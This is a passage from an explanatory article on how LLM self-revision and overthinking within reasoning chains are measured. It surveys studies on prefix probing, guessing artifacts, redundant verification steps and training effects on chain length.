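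Some models also change answers that have no clear fault. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. A model that almost always changes its answer replaces good clues as well as bad ones unless it has a rule for rejecting revisions.

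### Gains that come from formatting

A second attempt can raise the score just by giving an answer that the grading program can read. *The Calibration Floor* reports that this can happen when the first reply reaches its token limit before giving an answer.

The paper separates such gains from other changes by whether the program could read the answer before and after revision:

total change = change among answers readable both times + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

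On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, revision raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by 14.5 points. Of that gain, 13.8 points came from answers that became readable only after revision, and 0.7 points came from answers that were readable both times.

Formatting can also turn a gain into a loss. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B lost 5.3 points on MMLU with prompts that often caused the revised answer to be cut off. With better prompts and a larger token limit, it gained 8.0. Among answers that were readable both before and after revision, accuracy rose 0.4 points in the first setup and fell 2.3 in the second.

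*The Calibration Floor* describes the effect on readable answers as small and stable, but its figures include an exception. On ARC's science questions, Qwen3.5-0.8B gained 4.4 points among readable answers with the old prompts and lost 4.7 with the new ones, a change that better formatting alone can't explain.

The researchers also forced models to finish their existing reasoning with a valid answer. This cut the 9B model's gain on MMLU from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining points could be real corrections or an effect of the extra instruction. Across the eight cases with the most unreadable first answers, forcing an answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the gain among readable answers.

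Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra, gained between 8.0 and 27.5 points from revision. None of the gain came from questions where both answers were readable. Between 22% and 49% of the models' first answers were unreadable, and those were probably on harder questions, which take more tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether revision corrects mistakes on hard problems. A second attempt that finishes is still useful to the user, although a higher token limit might have achieved the same in one turn.

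Repeated prompting can produce real corrections. On TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.0 points among answers that were readable both times. But for the smallest models, most changes to readable answers were harmful.

Some of the gains Stav and colleagues found could also come from formatting, since they marked answers only as right or wrong. Both studies appeared in mid-2026, so neither covers models released later that year.

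### Why some studies find gains and others losses

Repeated prompting helped most when it added information missing from the first attempt. Stopping the model once it reaches the right answer uses the correct label, and a checklist gives the model the grading criteria. On BoolQ and CommonSenseQA, later prompts added no information, and asking the model to reconsider mostly led it to abandon right answers. SAT is the main exception, because the model can test its answer precisely against the formula without new information.

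The size of a gain can be misleading because it depends on starting accuracy. On SAT, Mistral Large gained 30 points and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained 3, but Mistral corrected half of its wrong answers, while Gemini corrected all of the few it had. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and lost 27% of its right ones. By the two-rate formula, corrections and losses at those rates would cancel out at 37% accuracy. The model started at 35.4%, so it had little left to gain.

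Scoring rules also affect the results. RefineBench passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, so a model can have a pass rate of 31% even if its answers meet most of the criteria. For example, if a model met each of ten criteria 89% of the time, and the failures were independent, about 31% of its answers would pass. A revision that fixed two of an answer's three failures would improve the answer, but it would still fail.

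Repeated prompting should also be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses in total, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Stav and colleagues left comparisons with such sampling methods to future work, so it is not yet known whether prompting a model again about its answer to a SAT puzzle works better than having it solve the puzzle again from scratch.

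## How overthinking is measured within one chain

Researchers can grade a model's answer after every turn of a conversation, but a chain of thought usually gives only one answer, at the end. To find out whether the model had the right answer earlier, researchers need a way to see its answer partway through the chain.

### Why length is a poor measure

The simplest method compares the accuracy of long and short chains. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to follow longer chains. But models write more on hard questions and also miss them more often. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, and 5,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 40% right. Long chains then look harmful, even if the model would have got only 20% of the hard questions right after 500 tokens. The researchers could not tell whether the extra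 length reflected harder questions or caused errors.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) measures how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is right. Bulut scored 192,315 attempts at maths problems by DeepSeek-R1 without reading them, using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. A randomly chosen right attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time (with ties counted as half), although most problems had only one other attempt to base the score on.

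Comparing several chains for the same question removes this problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) made this comparison and found that shorter chains were still generally more accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions the model sometimes got right. On those questions, accuracy was highest when a chain was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and both longer and much shorter chains did worse.

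The extra text in a long chain may not cause its errors. If the model makes a mistake early, the chain may grow long because the model keeps trying to recover. Researchers therefore compare different points on the same chain to isolate the effect of further reasoning.

### Prefix probing

Prefix probing means cutting a chain at several points and making the model answer from each part. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a version based on earlier work by Lanham and colleagues:

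1. Have the model write a full chain and a final answer.
2. Split the chain into steps.
3. Give the model the question and the first few steps, then add the marker that ends its reasoning and the opening words of an answer.
4. Record the answer, and repeat with one more step each time.

This example uses an invented question: "A fence is 12 metres long and has a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. How many posts does it have?" The right answer is 5. For each cut, the table shows one answer, then the number of right answers if the researcher samples 16.

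| Steps kept | Latest step | One answer | Right out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | "12 ÷ 3 = 4, so there are four sections." | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | "Each end needs a post, so there is one more post than sections." | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | "The posts are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres." | 5 | 16 |
| 4 | "The last post may belong to the next fence, so it doesn't count." | 4 | 3 |

The model finishes with 4, but the probes show that it could have answered correctly after the second step. Someone who saw only the final answer would conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

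The answers depend on what the chain says. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested five models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and cut the models' chains at every tenth of their length. The full chains raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points compared with no reasoning. Random text of the same length changed it by about four points at most, and a chain written for a different question usually lowered it.

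Probing can also create a false drop in accuracy. Qwen3-8B often put LaTeX formatting for a boxed answer in its chains, and this formatting made it more likely to choose option A when probed. Its measured accuracy fell sharply between the 90% mark and the end of the chain. Ballon and colleagues traced the fall to the formatting, though it could be mistaken for overthinking.

### Verbose and harmful overthinking

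Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, define overthinking by the first correct prefix, which is the shortest opening part of a chain from which the model gives the right answer. If Aᵢ is the answer after i steps, N is the number of steps and y is the right answer, then

τ = the smallest i for which Aᵢ = y

Any reasoning after step τ is overthinking. It is verbose if the final answer is still right (A_N = y) and harmful if the final answer is wrong (A_N ≠ y). In the fence example, τ is 2, and the overthinking is harmful because the final answer, 4, is wrong. If the model had stopped after step 3, the overthinking would have been verbose.

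Caldarella and colleagues split chains at line breaks. To force an answer, they added "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the beginning of a final answer. They tested five models that handle images and text on six benchmarks, including diagrams and illustrated maths problems. On average, stopping at the first correct prefix would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points. The gain was 3.9 to 7.8 points on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and more than 20 points for one model on the harder MathVision problems. Many of the first correct prefixes contained no reasoning.

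They also tested two models on text-only questions. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table gives percentages of all questions:

| Model | Test | Right with no reasoning | Right after full chain | Right if stopped at first correct prefix | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
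| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, apart from rounding. A question counts as harmful overthinking if the model was right at some point but wrong at the end, and these are exactly the questions that perfect stopping would correct. The gain from stopping and the rate of harmful overthinking are therefore the same finding. The AIME figures are rough because each year's competition has only 30 questions.

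On AIME, Qwen3's chains averaged 372.5 steps, but the first prefix that yielded a correct answer averaged 29.9 steps. No real system could use this stopping point, because finding it requires knowing the correct answer.

For the models that handle images, Caldarella and colleagues also tracked how long a chain kept a right answer after reaching it. The chance that the answer was still right fell to about 20% after roughly 100 more steps. This figure overstates the risk for a typical chain, because it comes only from chains that ran that long, and models write their longest chains on hard questions.

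### Measuring from the best point

A single answer from each cut can be right by luck. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 answers at each cut and used the share that were right, P(k), as the accuracy after k steps. Their reference point, k*, is the earliest position with the highest accuracy. They then calculate two measures:

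- Overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n), the share of reasoning tokens written after the best point.
- Accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n), the accuracy lost between the best point and the end.

Here L(k) is the number of tokens in the first k steps, and n is the total number of steps. In the fence example, the best point is after step three, where all 16 answers are right. If every step is 20 tokens long, the overthinking ratio is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Accuracy then falls to 3 out of 16, a loss of 81 percentage points.

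Guan and colleagues applied this to six models and 963 questions, with 16 chains per question from each model. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the best point, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below its peak. The results differed widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tokens after best point (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy of original final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
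| MATH-500, competition maths | 78.8 | 1.8 | 94.6 |
| AIME, harder competition maths | 57.2 | 4.9 | 67.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 59.9 | 12.4 | 62.1 |
| GPQA, science | 61.4 | 17.0 | 63.2 |

MATH had the most redundant reasoning and the smallest loss of accuracy. Among the models, Qwen3-30B wrote the largest share of its tokens after the best point, 74.4%, but lost the least accuracy, 5.6 points. A lot of unnecessary text is therefore an unreliable sign that a model is replacing right answers with wrong ones.

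The loss on MATH is small partly because accuracy there is high. A model that ends up right on about 95% of questions can't have lost much more than 5 points. The loss is about a third of the final error rate on MATH, about the same on LiveCodeBench, and only 15% on AIME.

The overthinking ratio also includes chains that never reach the right answer. If all the probes fail, every position scores zero. The measure picks the earliest of the tied positions, which is the start, so it counts the whole chain as overthinking. For these chains, the ratio shows that the reasoning didn't help, not that the model had already solved the problem.

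Even two chains that the same model wrote for the same question differed by an average of 20 points in overthinking ratio and 10 points in accuracy lost.

### How much could be guessing

Stopping at the first correct prefix gives a model credit for any correct answer along the way, even a lucky guess. Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on 44.2% of the GPQA questions, and in half of those cases an earlier prefix had given the right one. The same was true of 57% of InternS1's wrong final answers. With four options, two blind guesses before the final answer would include the right one 44% of the time, and three would do so 58% of the time. The chains averaged more than 100 steps, so the models had ample opportunity to make two or three guesses. The rates alone can't rule out guessing, though they don't prove it either.

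The same objection applies to *ThinkBrake* (2025), which reports that stopping at the right sentence would correct 61% of failures on AIME. Its test makes the model answer at the end of every sentence and counts a failure as recoverable if any of those answers is right.

Guan and colleagues sample 16 answers at each cut, which reduces the effect of chance, but they then choose the best position, which favors positions that scored well by luck. Their chains averaged 8,281 tokens, with a cut about every 256, or roughly 32 positions. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 50% at every position, so further reasoning changes nothing. The last position will average 8 right answers out of 16, but the best of the 32 will average about 12. The measure would then show a loss of about 25 percentage points, all of it due to chance.

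Most real chains should be less noisy than this. If the true chance of a right answer is 98% throughout, the false loss can't average more than 2 points, and if that chance is zero, there is no false loss. But random variation alone would produce the whole 9.03 points if just 36% of chains had a 50% chance of a right answer throughout and the rest were certain to be right or wrong.

An appendix to the paper by Guan and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the real effect of chance. They randomly discarded some of the 16 answers at each position and recalculated both measures:

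| Answers per position | Tokens after best point (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7 | 11.07 |
| 8 | 69.1 | 9.87 |
| 12 | 66.2 | 9.34 |
| 16 | 64.3 | 9.03 |

Without chance effects, the loss would be the same in every row. Instead, it shrinks as the number of answers grows and is still shrinking at 16 answers. The confidence interval for the loss, 8.36 to 9.72 points, does not account for these chance effects because the calculation treats the probe results as fixed.

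Random error in an average usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The formula 7.0 + 8.2/√m, where m is the number of answers per position, matches all four losses to within about 0.03 points. With unlimited answers, the second term would be zero and the loss would be about 7 points. This rough extrapolation from four values suggests that chance accounts for about 2 of the 9 points, far less than in the 50% example.

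### Losses that only hindsight can see

Choosing the best point after seeing how the chain ends creates another problem, which more probes would not fix. Suppose that partway through each of 100 chains, the model has a 50% chance of giving the right answer and a 50% chance of giving a particular wrong one. After further reasoning, 70 chains end with the right answer and 30 with the wrong one. Continuing has raised accuracy from 50% to 70%. Yet each of the 30 failures has gone from a 50% chance of being right to zero, so the average accuracy degradation across all 100 chains is 15 points.

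Multiple-choice questions can combine both problems. Suppose a model picks at random among four options at ten positions, then ends on a wrong one. Its true accuracy falls from 25% to zero, but the best of the ten positions will score about 42% on average. The measured loss is therefore about 42 points, although the model was right only by chance. This may be one reason GPQA shows the largest loss.

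Ballon and colleagues compare answers at two points fixed in advance, before any reasoning and after all of it, instead of choosing the best point. Between these points, models went from right to wrong on 7–11% of GPQA questions and 4–5% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broader academic test. Some of the lost answers may still have been lucky first guesses. More answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and accuracy on GPQA rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full chain.

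Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether accuracy falls within a chain by more than chance would explain. They cut chains at random positions and sampled eight answers at each cut. For each chain, they fitted the closest accuracy curve that never falls, then simulated how large the apparent losses would be if that curve were true and only the sampling varied. The observed losses were larger in every setting they tested, so some right answers do become less likely as a chain goes on.

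The excess was small, averaging 1.17 points and reaching at most 3.55, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. These figures average over all pairs of earlier and later positions, many of which show no fall, so they are not directly comparable with the 9.03-point drop from the best position to the last.

### Replies to the guessing objection

Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking in 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. They argue that random guessing should instead affect multiple-choice questions most, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only a few options.

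This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rates are shares of solved questions, which must include those the model got right partway through but wrong at the end. Suppose a model makes an independent random guess at each of ten points, and the last guess is its final answer. With four options, it is right at least once on 94% of questions and right at the end on 25%, so 74% of the solved questions end wrong. With 20 equally plausible answers, the figures are 40% and 5%, so 88% of the solved questions end wrong. Guessing alone can therefore produce a higher rate for free-form questions than for multiple-choice ones.

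Guan and colleagues' results also show the opposite pattern, with a loss on multiple-choice GPQA more than three times the loss on free-form AIME. The two studies used different models, but their counting methods may also contribute to the difference. Caldarella and colleagues count a failed chain as harmful overthinking if it gives the right answer at even one cut, whereas one right answer out of 16 adds only about 6 points to Guan and colleagues' measure. Some of the AIME chains in Caldarella and colleagues' study may have reached the right number only briefly.

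Caldarella and colleagues also repeated their test on one model with different random seeds and a reworded prompt. The ranking of questions by first correct prefix stayed much the same. Difficulty could also explain this stability. A model can answer easy questions immediately in every run, and the researchers assigned the full chain length to any question it never solved.

Verbose overthinking is easier to separate from luck. *Settle* (2026) looks for the first position where the probed answer is right and stays right at every later probe, so a single lucky answer doesn't count. Qwen3-4B reached such a point in 87.8% of its chains on MATH-500, typically about a fifth of the way through. This is consistent with Guan and colleagues' finding that nearly four fifths of the tokens on this benchmark come after the best point.

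Under this stricter rule, stopping at the stable point raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but only from 94.0% to 95.4% with twice that limit. Most of the larger gain probably came from chains that reached the limit before giving an answer.

### Separating a fragile answer from a guess

A right answer is fragile if the model clearly favours it at some point but tends to abandon it when it continues reasoning. One possible test is to rerun the questions on which the model abandoned a right answer and see whether it does so again. If it often does, the pattern is tied to those questions, but the right answers aren't necessarily fragile, since the model may find the questions hard and guess in every run.

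Another test takes the prefix that produced a correct answer, removes the words that forced the model to answer, and samples many continuations. If most of them end in a wrong answer, the correct answer may have been fragile. But the result would be the same if the model had guessed correctly on a question it couldn't solve.

Combining these continuations with repeated immediate answers would help distinguish fragility from a lucky guess. In the fence example, 15 of 16 immediate answers after the second step are correct, so a lucky guess is unlikely. If most continuations from that step still ended with the wrong answer, 4, that would be good evidence of fragility. If only 4 of the 16 immediate answers were correct, guessing would be the simpler explanation.

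*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses the model's confidence to filter out weak guesses. It counts a prefix as having reached the final answer only when confidence is more than halfway from its level without reasoning to its level after the full chain. But Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose along the chain for wrong answers as well as right ones, so it is an imperfect filter.

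The number of samples matters for continuations too. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled the rest of a chain from every token or sentence. With 20 samples per position, real changes were hard to tell from noise. With hundreds, most fluctuations disappeared, leaving long stable stretches and a few sharp changes. A sharp, lasting fall in the share of right answers would be much better evidence of harmful overthinking than one right answer followed by a wrong one.

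From some points on a chain, the model reaches the right answer in some continuations but not in others. Bulut took 148 cases in which one, two or three of four continuations had succeeded and ran four more for each. In 55 of them, three to five of the eight continuations were right. At such a point, a single probe that finds the right answer is weak evidence that the model can reach it reliably.

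## Correct steps that do not advance the solution

In the chains that Guan and colleagues tested, nearly two thirds of the tokens came after the best point. Much of this extra text is correct. A model may restate a result, recalculate it, or solve the whole problem again by another method without making a mistake. A step is valid but unnecessary if it is correct but brings the solution no closer.

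Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, sort these steps into five kinds and illustrate them with a word problem about tickets to a game. Ten adults pay $8 each, and the adults and 11 children pay $124 in total. The task is to find the price of a child's ticket, which takes three steps:

1. Adults: 10 × 8 = $80
2. Children: 124 − 80 = $44
3. One child: 44 ÷ 11 = $4

The table shows, in shortened form, how each kind of unnecessary step can pad out the first line.

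| Kind | Text |
|---|---|
| Duplication | The same line again |
| Paraphrase | 10 multiplied by 8 equals $80. |
| Excessive splitting | There are 10 adults. The number to multiply by is 8. Multiplying them gives 80. The result is $80. |
| Circular reasoning | $80 divided by 10 adults is $8 each, and 10 times $8 is $80 again. |
| Irrelevant truth | The adults spent this money on tickets and not on snacks. The group could be a family. |

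The circular steps can't catch a misreading, even though they look like a check. If the model had read $8 as $9, it would have calculated $90, divided by 10 and got $9 back. The irrelevant example is also not strictly valid, since nothing in the problem rules out snacks.

### Evaluators that score truth

A step evaluator is a model that scores each step of a solution. Developers use them to find faulty reasoning, and sometimes to supply rewards during training. Lee and Yu tested whether they also detect unnecessary steps by adding such steps to 7,473 solutions from GSM8K, with one of five kinds in each solution. A program made the duplicates, and GPT-4o wrote the other four kinds. The table gives the percentage of steps that each evaluator kept.

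| Evaluator | Duplicate | Paraphrase | Split | Circular | Irrelevant | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, 34B | 77.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 37.6 | 3.3 | 91–96 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 85.8 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 91.2 | 84.7 | 87–93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 83.7 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 95–96 |
| CAID, Lee and Yu's own measure | 0.0 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 1.9 | 16.0 | 48–58 |

The 72-billion-parameter evaluator kept 83.7% of exact copies, not much less than the 95.2% of original steps it kept in the same solutions. ThinkPRM and the Qwen evaluator mainly check for mistakes, and a copy of a correct line contains none. More surprisingly, ReasonEval also kept most of the duplicates, even though it produces a separate score for redundancy.

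A perfect evaluator would not score zero on split steps, because deleting all the pieces would delete the calculation. Lee and Yu replaced each original calculation with about five pieces, whereas they inserted the other kinds of step alongside the original line.

The test shows what evaluators overlook, but not how often models write such steps, because the researchers put them there.

### Four signals of a useless step

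CAID (Context-Aware Information Density) combines four signals. In the formulas below, Sₜ is the current step, Q is the question and Cₜ₋₁ is all the reasoning before it. A small language model turns each text into a vector, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is close to 1 when the texts are similar.

| Signal | Formula | Flagged if | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous step | cos(Sₜ, Sₜ₋₁) | above 0.85 | Delete |
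| Relevance to the question | cos(Sₜ, Q) | below 0.25 | Delete |
| Information density | log PPL(Sₜ) / length(Sₜ) | below 0.1 | Merge |
| Progress ("semantic delta") | 1 − cos(Cₜ₋₁, Cₜ₋₁ + Sₜ) | below 0.03 × 0.95ᵗ | Merge |

PPL stands for perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model (here the small, old GPT-2) predicts a text. The logarithm of perplexity is normally already an average per token, so dividing by length again penalizes long steps. With a log-perplexity of 3, a 20-token step would score 0.15 and pass, while a 40-token step would score 0.075 and fail.

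Progress measures how far a new step moves the vector for the whole chain. A step moves this vector less when the chain is already long, so the threshold falls from about 0.029 at the first step to 0.018 at the tenth.

CAID always flags a copy that directly follows its original, because the two have a similarity of 1. But it also flagged about half of the original steps, nearly all of them for merging. One of these steps was "Each child's ticket is $4", which came immediately after the calculation that gave 4.

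None of the four formulas checks the logic or uses the right answer. A correction that changes one digit may look almost identical to the line it corrects, so CAID could delete it as a repetition.

### What happens when the steps are removed

To test whether the flagged steps mattered, Lee and Yu had Llama-3.1-8B write ordinary chains of thought and then compressed them. Their program deleted some steps, and a language model merged others into shorter ones. They then removed the final answer from each compressed chain and had Llama answer from what remained.

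| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 214.6 | 148.0 | 31.0 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 327.7 | 154.4 | 52.9 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 277.8 | 156.7 | 43.6 | 83.7 | 84.6 |

Deleting half the steps at random on GSM8K saved 32.9% of the tokens, about as much as CAID, but accuracy fell to 66.7%, far lower than with CAID. This comparison is biased towards CAID because CAID merges steps, which preserves content that deletion removes. Merging randomly chosen steps would have been a fairer control. When Lee and Yu kept the merging procedure but used the Qwen or ThinkPRM evaluator to choose the steps, accuracy stayed between 79.8% and 83.0%, but the chains shrank by less than 8%.

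Some steps that seem to make no progress turned out to matter. A milder version of the program, which only deleted steps without using the progress signal, saved 20.1% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 84.5%. When it also deleted the low-progress steps, accuracy fell to 76.7%, 5.4 points below the original chains. In the ticket problem, "124 − 80 = $44" resembles the line before it and might barely move the vector, but the next line depends on the 44.

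The version that lost 5.4 points had deleted 72.5% of all steps, and random deletion lost 15.3 points by removing only half. Most of the low-progress steps therefore probably were dispensable. (The token figures for this version are odd, since it deleted far more steps than the milder one but reportedly saved fewer tokens, 11.2%.)

These chains were only a few hundred tokens long. Reasoning models often write thousands, and the unnecessary text tends to consist of whole extra solutions and repeated checks.

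### Repeated solutions in long chains

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to add 2 and 3. It reached 5 in 39 tokens but continued to a total of 901, solving the problem 13 times. It counted objects, subtracted to check, set up an equation, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, so six solutions repeated a strategy the model had already used.

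On three sets of maths problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 solutions per response. When a response contained a right answer anywhere, the first solution was right more than 92% of the time. In the remaining cases, a later solution was the first to be right. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, and the third was more likely to use a different one.

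Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the easiest two levels of the MATH-500 set, compared with 3.9 on the hardest two. This may be partly because solutions to easy problems are short, which leaves room for another.

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, looked at how the parts of a chain relate to one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each chain into passages that each propose an answer, and labelled every passage as confirming the one before it, correcting it, going back to an earlier line of reasoning or trying a new approach. The researchers then drew each chain as a graph, with a point for every distinct answer. Among chains with at least three distinct answers, they found two patterns:

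- **Explorer.** The model moves between several answers and sometimes returns to one it had dropped. Any of them may be the right one. Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, followed this pattern.
- **Late Landing.** The model works through a series of wrong answers, and the right one usually comes last. It then confirms that answer repeatedly. Qwen3-32B and two others followed this pattern.

The extra steps in an Explorer chain are mainly alternatives, while those in a Late Landing chain are mainly checks. Exploring can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

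Some of the repeated checks that looked redundant were useful. In a test on date calculations, the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B once it had confirmed an answer twice in a row. This cut its average output from 4,000 words to 1,874, but accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. When they waited for a third confirmation, accuracy was 80.2% and the average output was 2,463 words. Evidently the model had often confirmed a wrong answer twice and would have corrected it later.

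### How often a check catches an error

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. A language model marked every place where a chain stated a possible final answer, and the researchers compared each answer with the next. The answer stayed the same in more than 90% of these comparisons. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of them.

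Kang and colleagues count a repeated answer as a confirmation even when it is wrong. In that case the check failed to catch an error, so it was not redundant. The percentages are also based on steps between answers rather than on chains, so a chain that confirms its answer five times is counted five times.

Reasoning after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. A gain of that size can eliminate a substantial share of the remaining errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so it gave about a quarter more wrong answers. The program that detected answers may have caused some of that loss by sometimes stopping the chain too early.

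In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied re-checks in the middle of a reasoning chain, such as recalculating a sum or testing a condition. They distinguish these from rethinking, in which the model changes its approach. GPT-5 labelled the steps and classified 85–95% of re-checks as finding no error.

That range may not hold for other problems. Long and colleagues also collected about 10,000 re-checks from older competition problems, and GPT-5, again the judge, classified about 30% of them as finding or correcting an error. The researchers don't explain the difference.

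Their main experiment tested what happens when a model skips re-checks. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a re-check, the software inserted an instruction to move on. A selective version did this only if more than 80% of the most similar past re-checks had found nothing.

| Model | All re-checks: change in accuracy (points) | All: reduction in length (%) | Selected re-checks: change in accuracy (points) | Selected: reduction in length (%) |
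|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.39 | 11.4 | +0.48 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.45 | 11.0 | −0.88 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | −1.70 | 12.7 | +0.57 | 8.9 |

Skipping every detected re-check lowered average accuracy for all three models, so the minority of re-checks that find errors matter. Selective skipping kept most of the savings with little or no loss in average accuracy. The small gains could be noise, since changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.2.

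A model can spend a larger share of its tokens on checking when problems are easy and mistakes are less likely. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labelled every sentence in models' solutions by its purpose. Qwen3-32B spent 10.5% of its tokens on checking in olympiad problems but 55.9% in the much easier problems of GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1 spent 10.2% and 8.2%, respectively.

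Among 500 olympiad solutions, those with a larger share of checking were more likely to be correct, as were those that more often checked after stating an answer. Checking immediately after a tentative idea was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and a model may be more likely to reach the checking stage on problems it can solve.

Recalculating the same numbers is a sign that a reasoning chain may be wrong. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong chains of similar length from a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. In the shortest fifth, wrong chains had 14.6 recalculations per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. The gap appeared in every fifth except the longest. But the chains came from different problems, so harder problems could have caused both the recalculation and the wrong answers.

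### When a redundant check is worth its cost

A check can be worthwhile even if it almost always confirms the result. Suppose 5% of a model's results are wrong, and a check detects 40% of the errors and leads to a successful repair half of the time. Then it fixes

0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01

or one result in 100. If the check never spoils a right result, it cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, although 98 of every 100 checks find nothing. With 200 tokens per check, each extra right result costs 20,000 tokens. That might be a good price for a medicine dose and a bad one for a pub quiz.

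Repairing errors matters as much as detecting them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through the command line. They almost always checked a finished solution, and 92.7% of the errors their checks reported were real. But the agents missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found.

The best checks use information that the original step did not. In the ticket problem, dividing $80 by 10 only reverses the multiplication. Putting the answer back into the problem gives 10 × 8 + 11 × 4 = 124, which matches the total the families paid. This check would expose most mistakes in the three steps. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) matches other checks to the errors they catch. Rebuilding the equation from the question can reveal a missing operation, and checking the unit can reveal an answer in hours where the question asks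 for minutes. A program can do many of these checks without using the model's tokens or relying on its judgement.

Repeating a check by the same method can still catch random slips, such as a miscopied digit, but it is unlikely to catch a misunderstanding, because the model will probably repeat it.

### Why training may produce unnecessary steps

One demonstrated reason models keep writing after their first answer is that they imitate training examples that do the same. Kang and colleagues took long reasoning chains that reached the right answer and cut them after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two small models on each version, using the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on chains with six answers wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their own first answer than models trained on chains with one.

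They were also 4.05 points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra passages show the model several ways to solve a problem. If so, text that adds little when a model is solving a problem can still be useful in training.

A flaw in a common training formula can lengthen wrong answers. The formula belongs to GRPO, the method of relative scoring behind DeepSeek-R1. It divides an attempt's score, A, which is negative for worse-than-average attempts, by the attempt's length, so each token receives

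A / number of tokens

Dividing by answer length gives long wrong answers a weaker penalty per token. For a wrong answer with A = −1, each token receives −0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens but only −0.0001 if it has 10,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested a version without this division on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. This version also dropped an adjustment for question difficulty, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the division.

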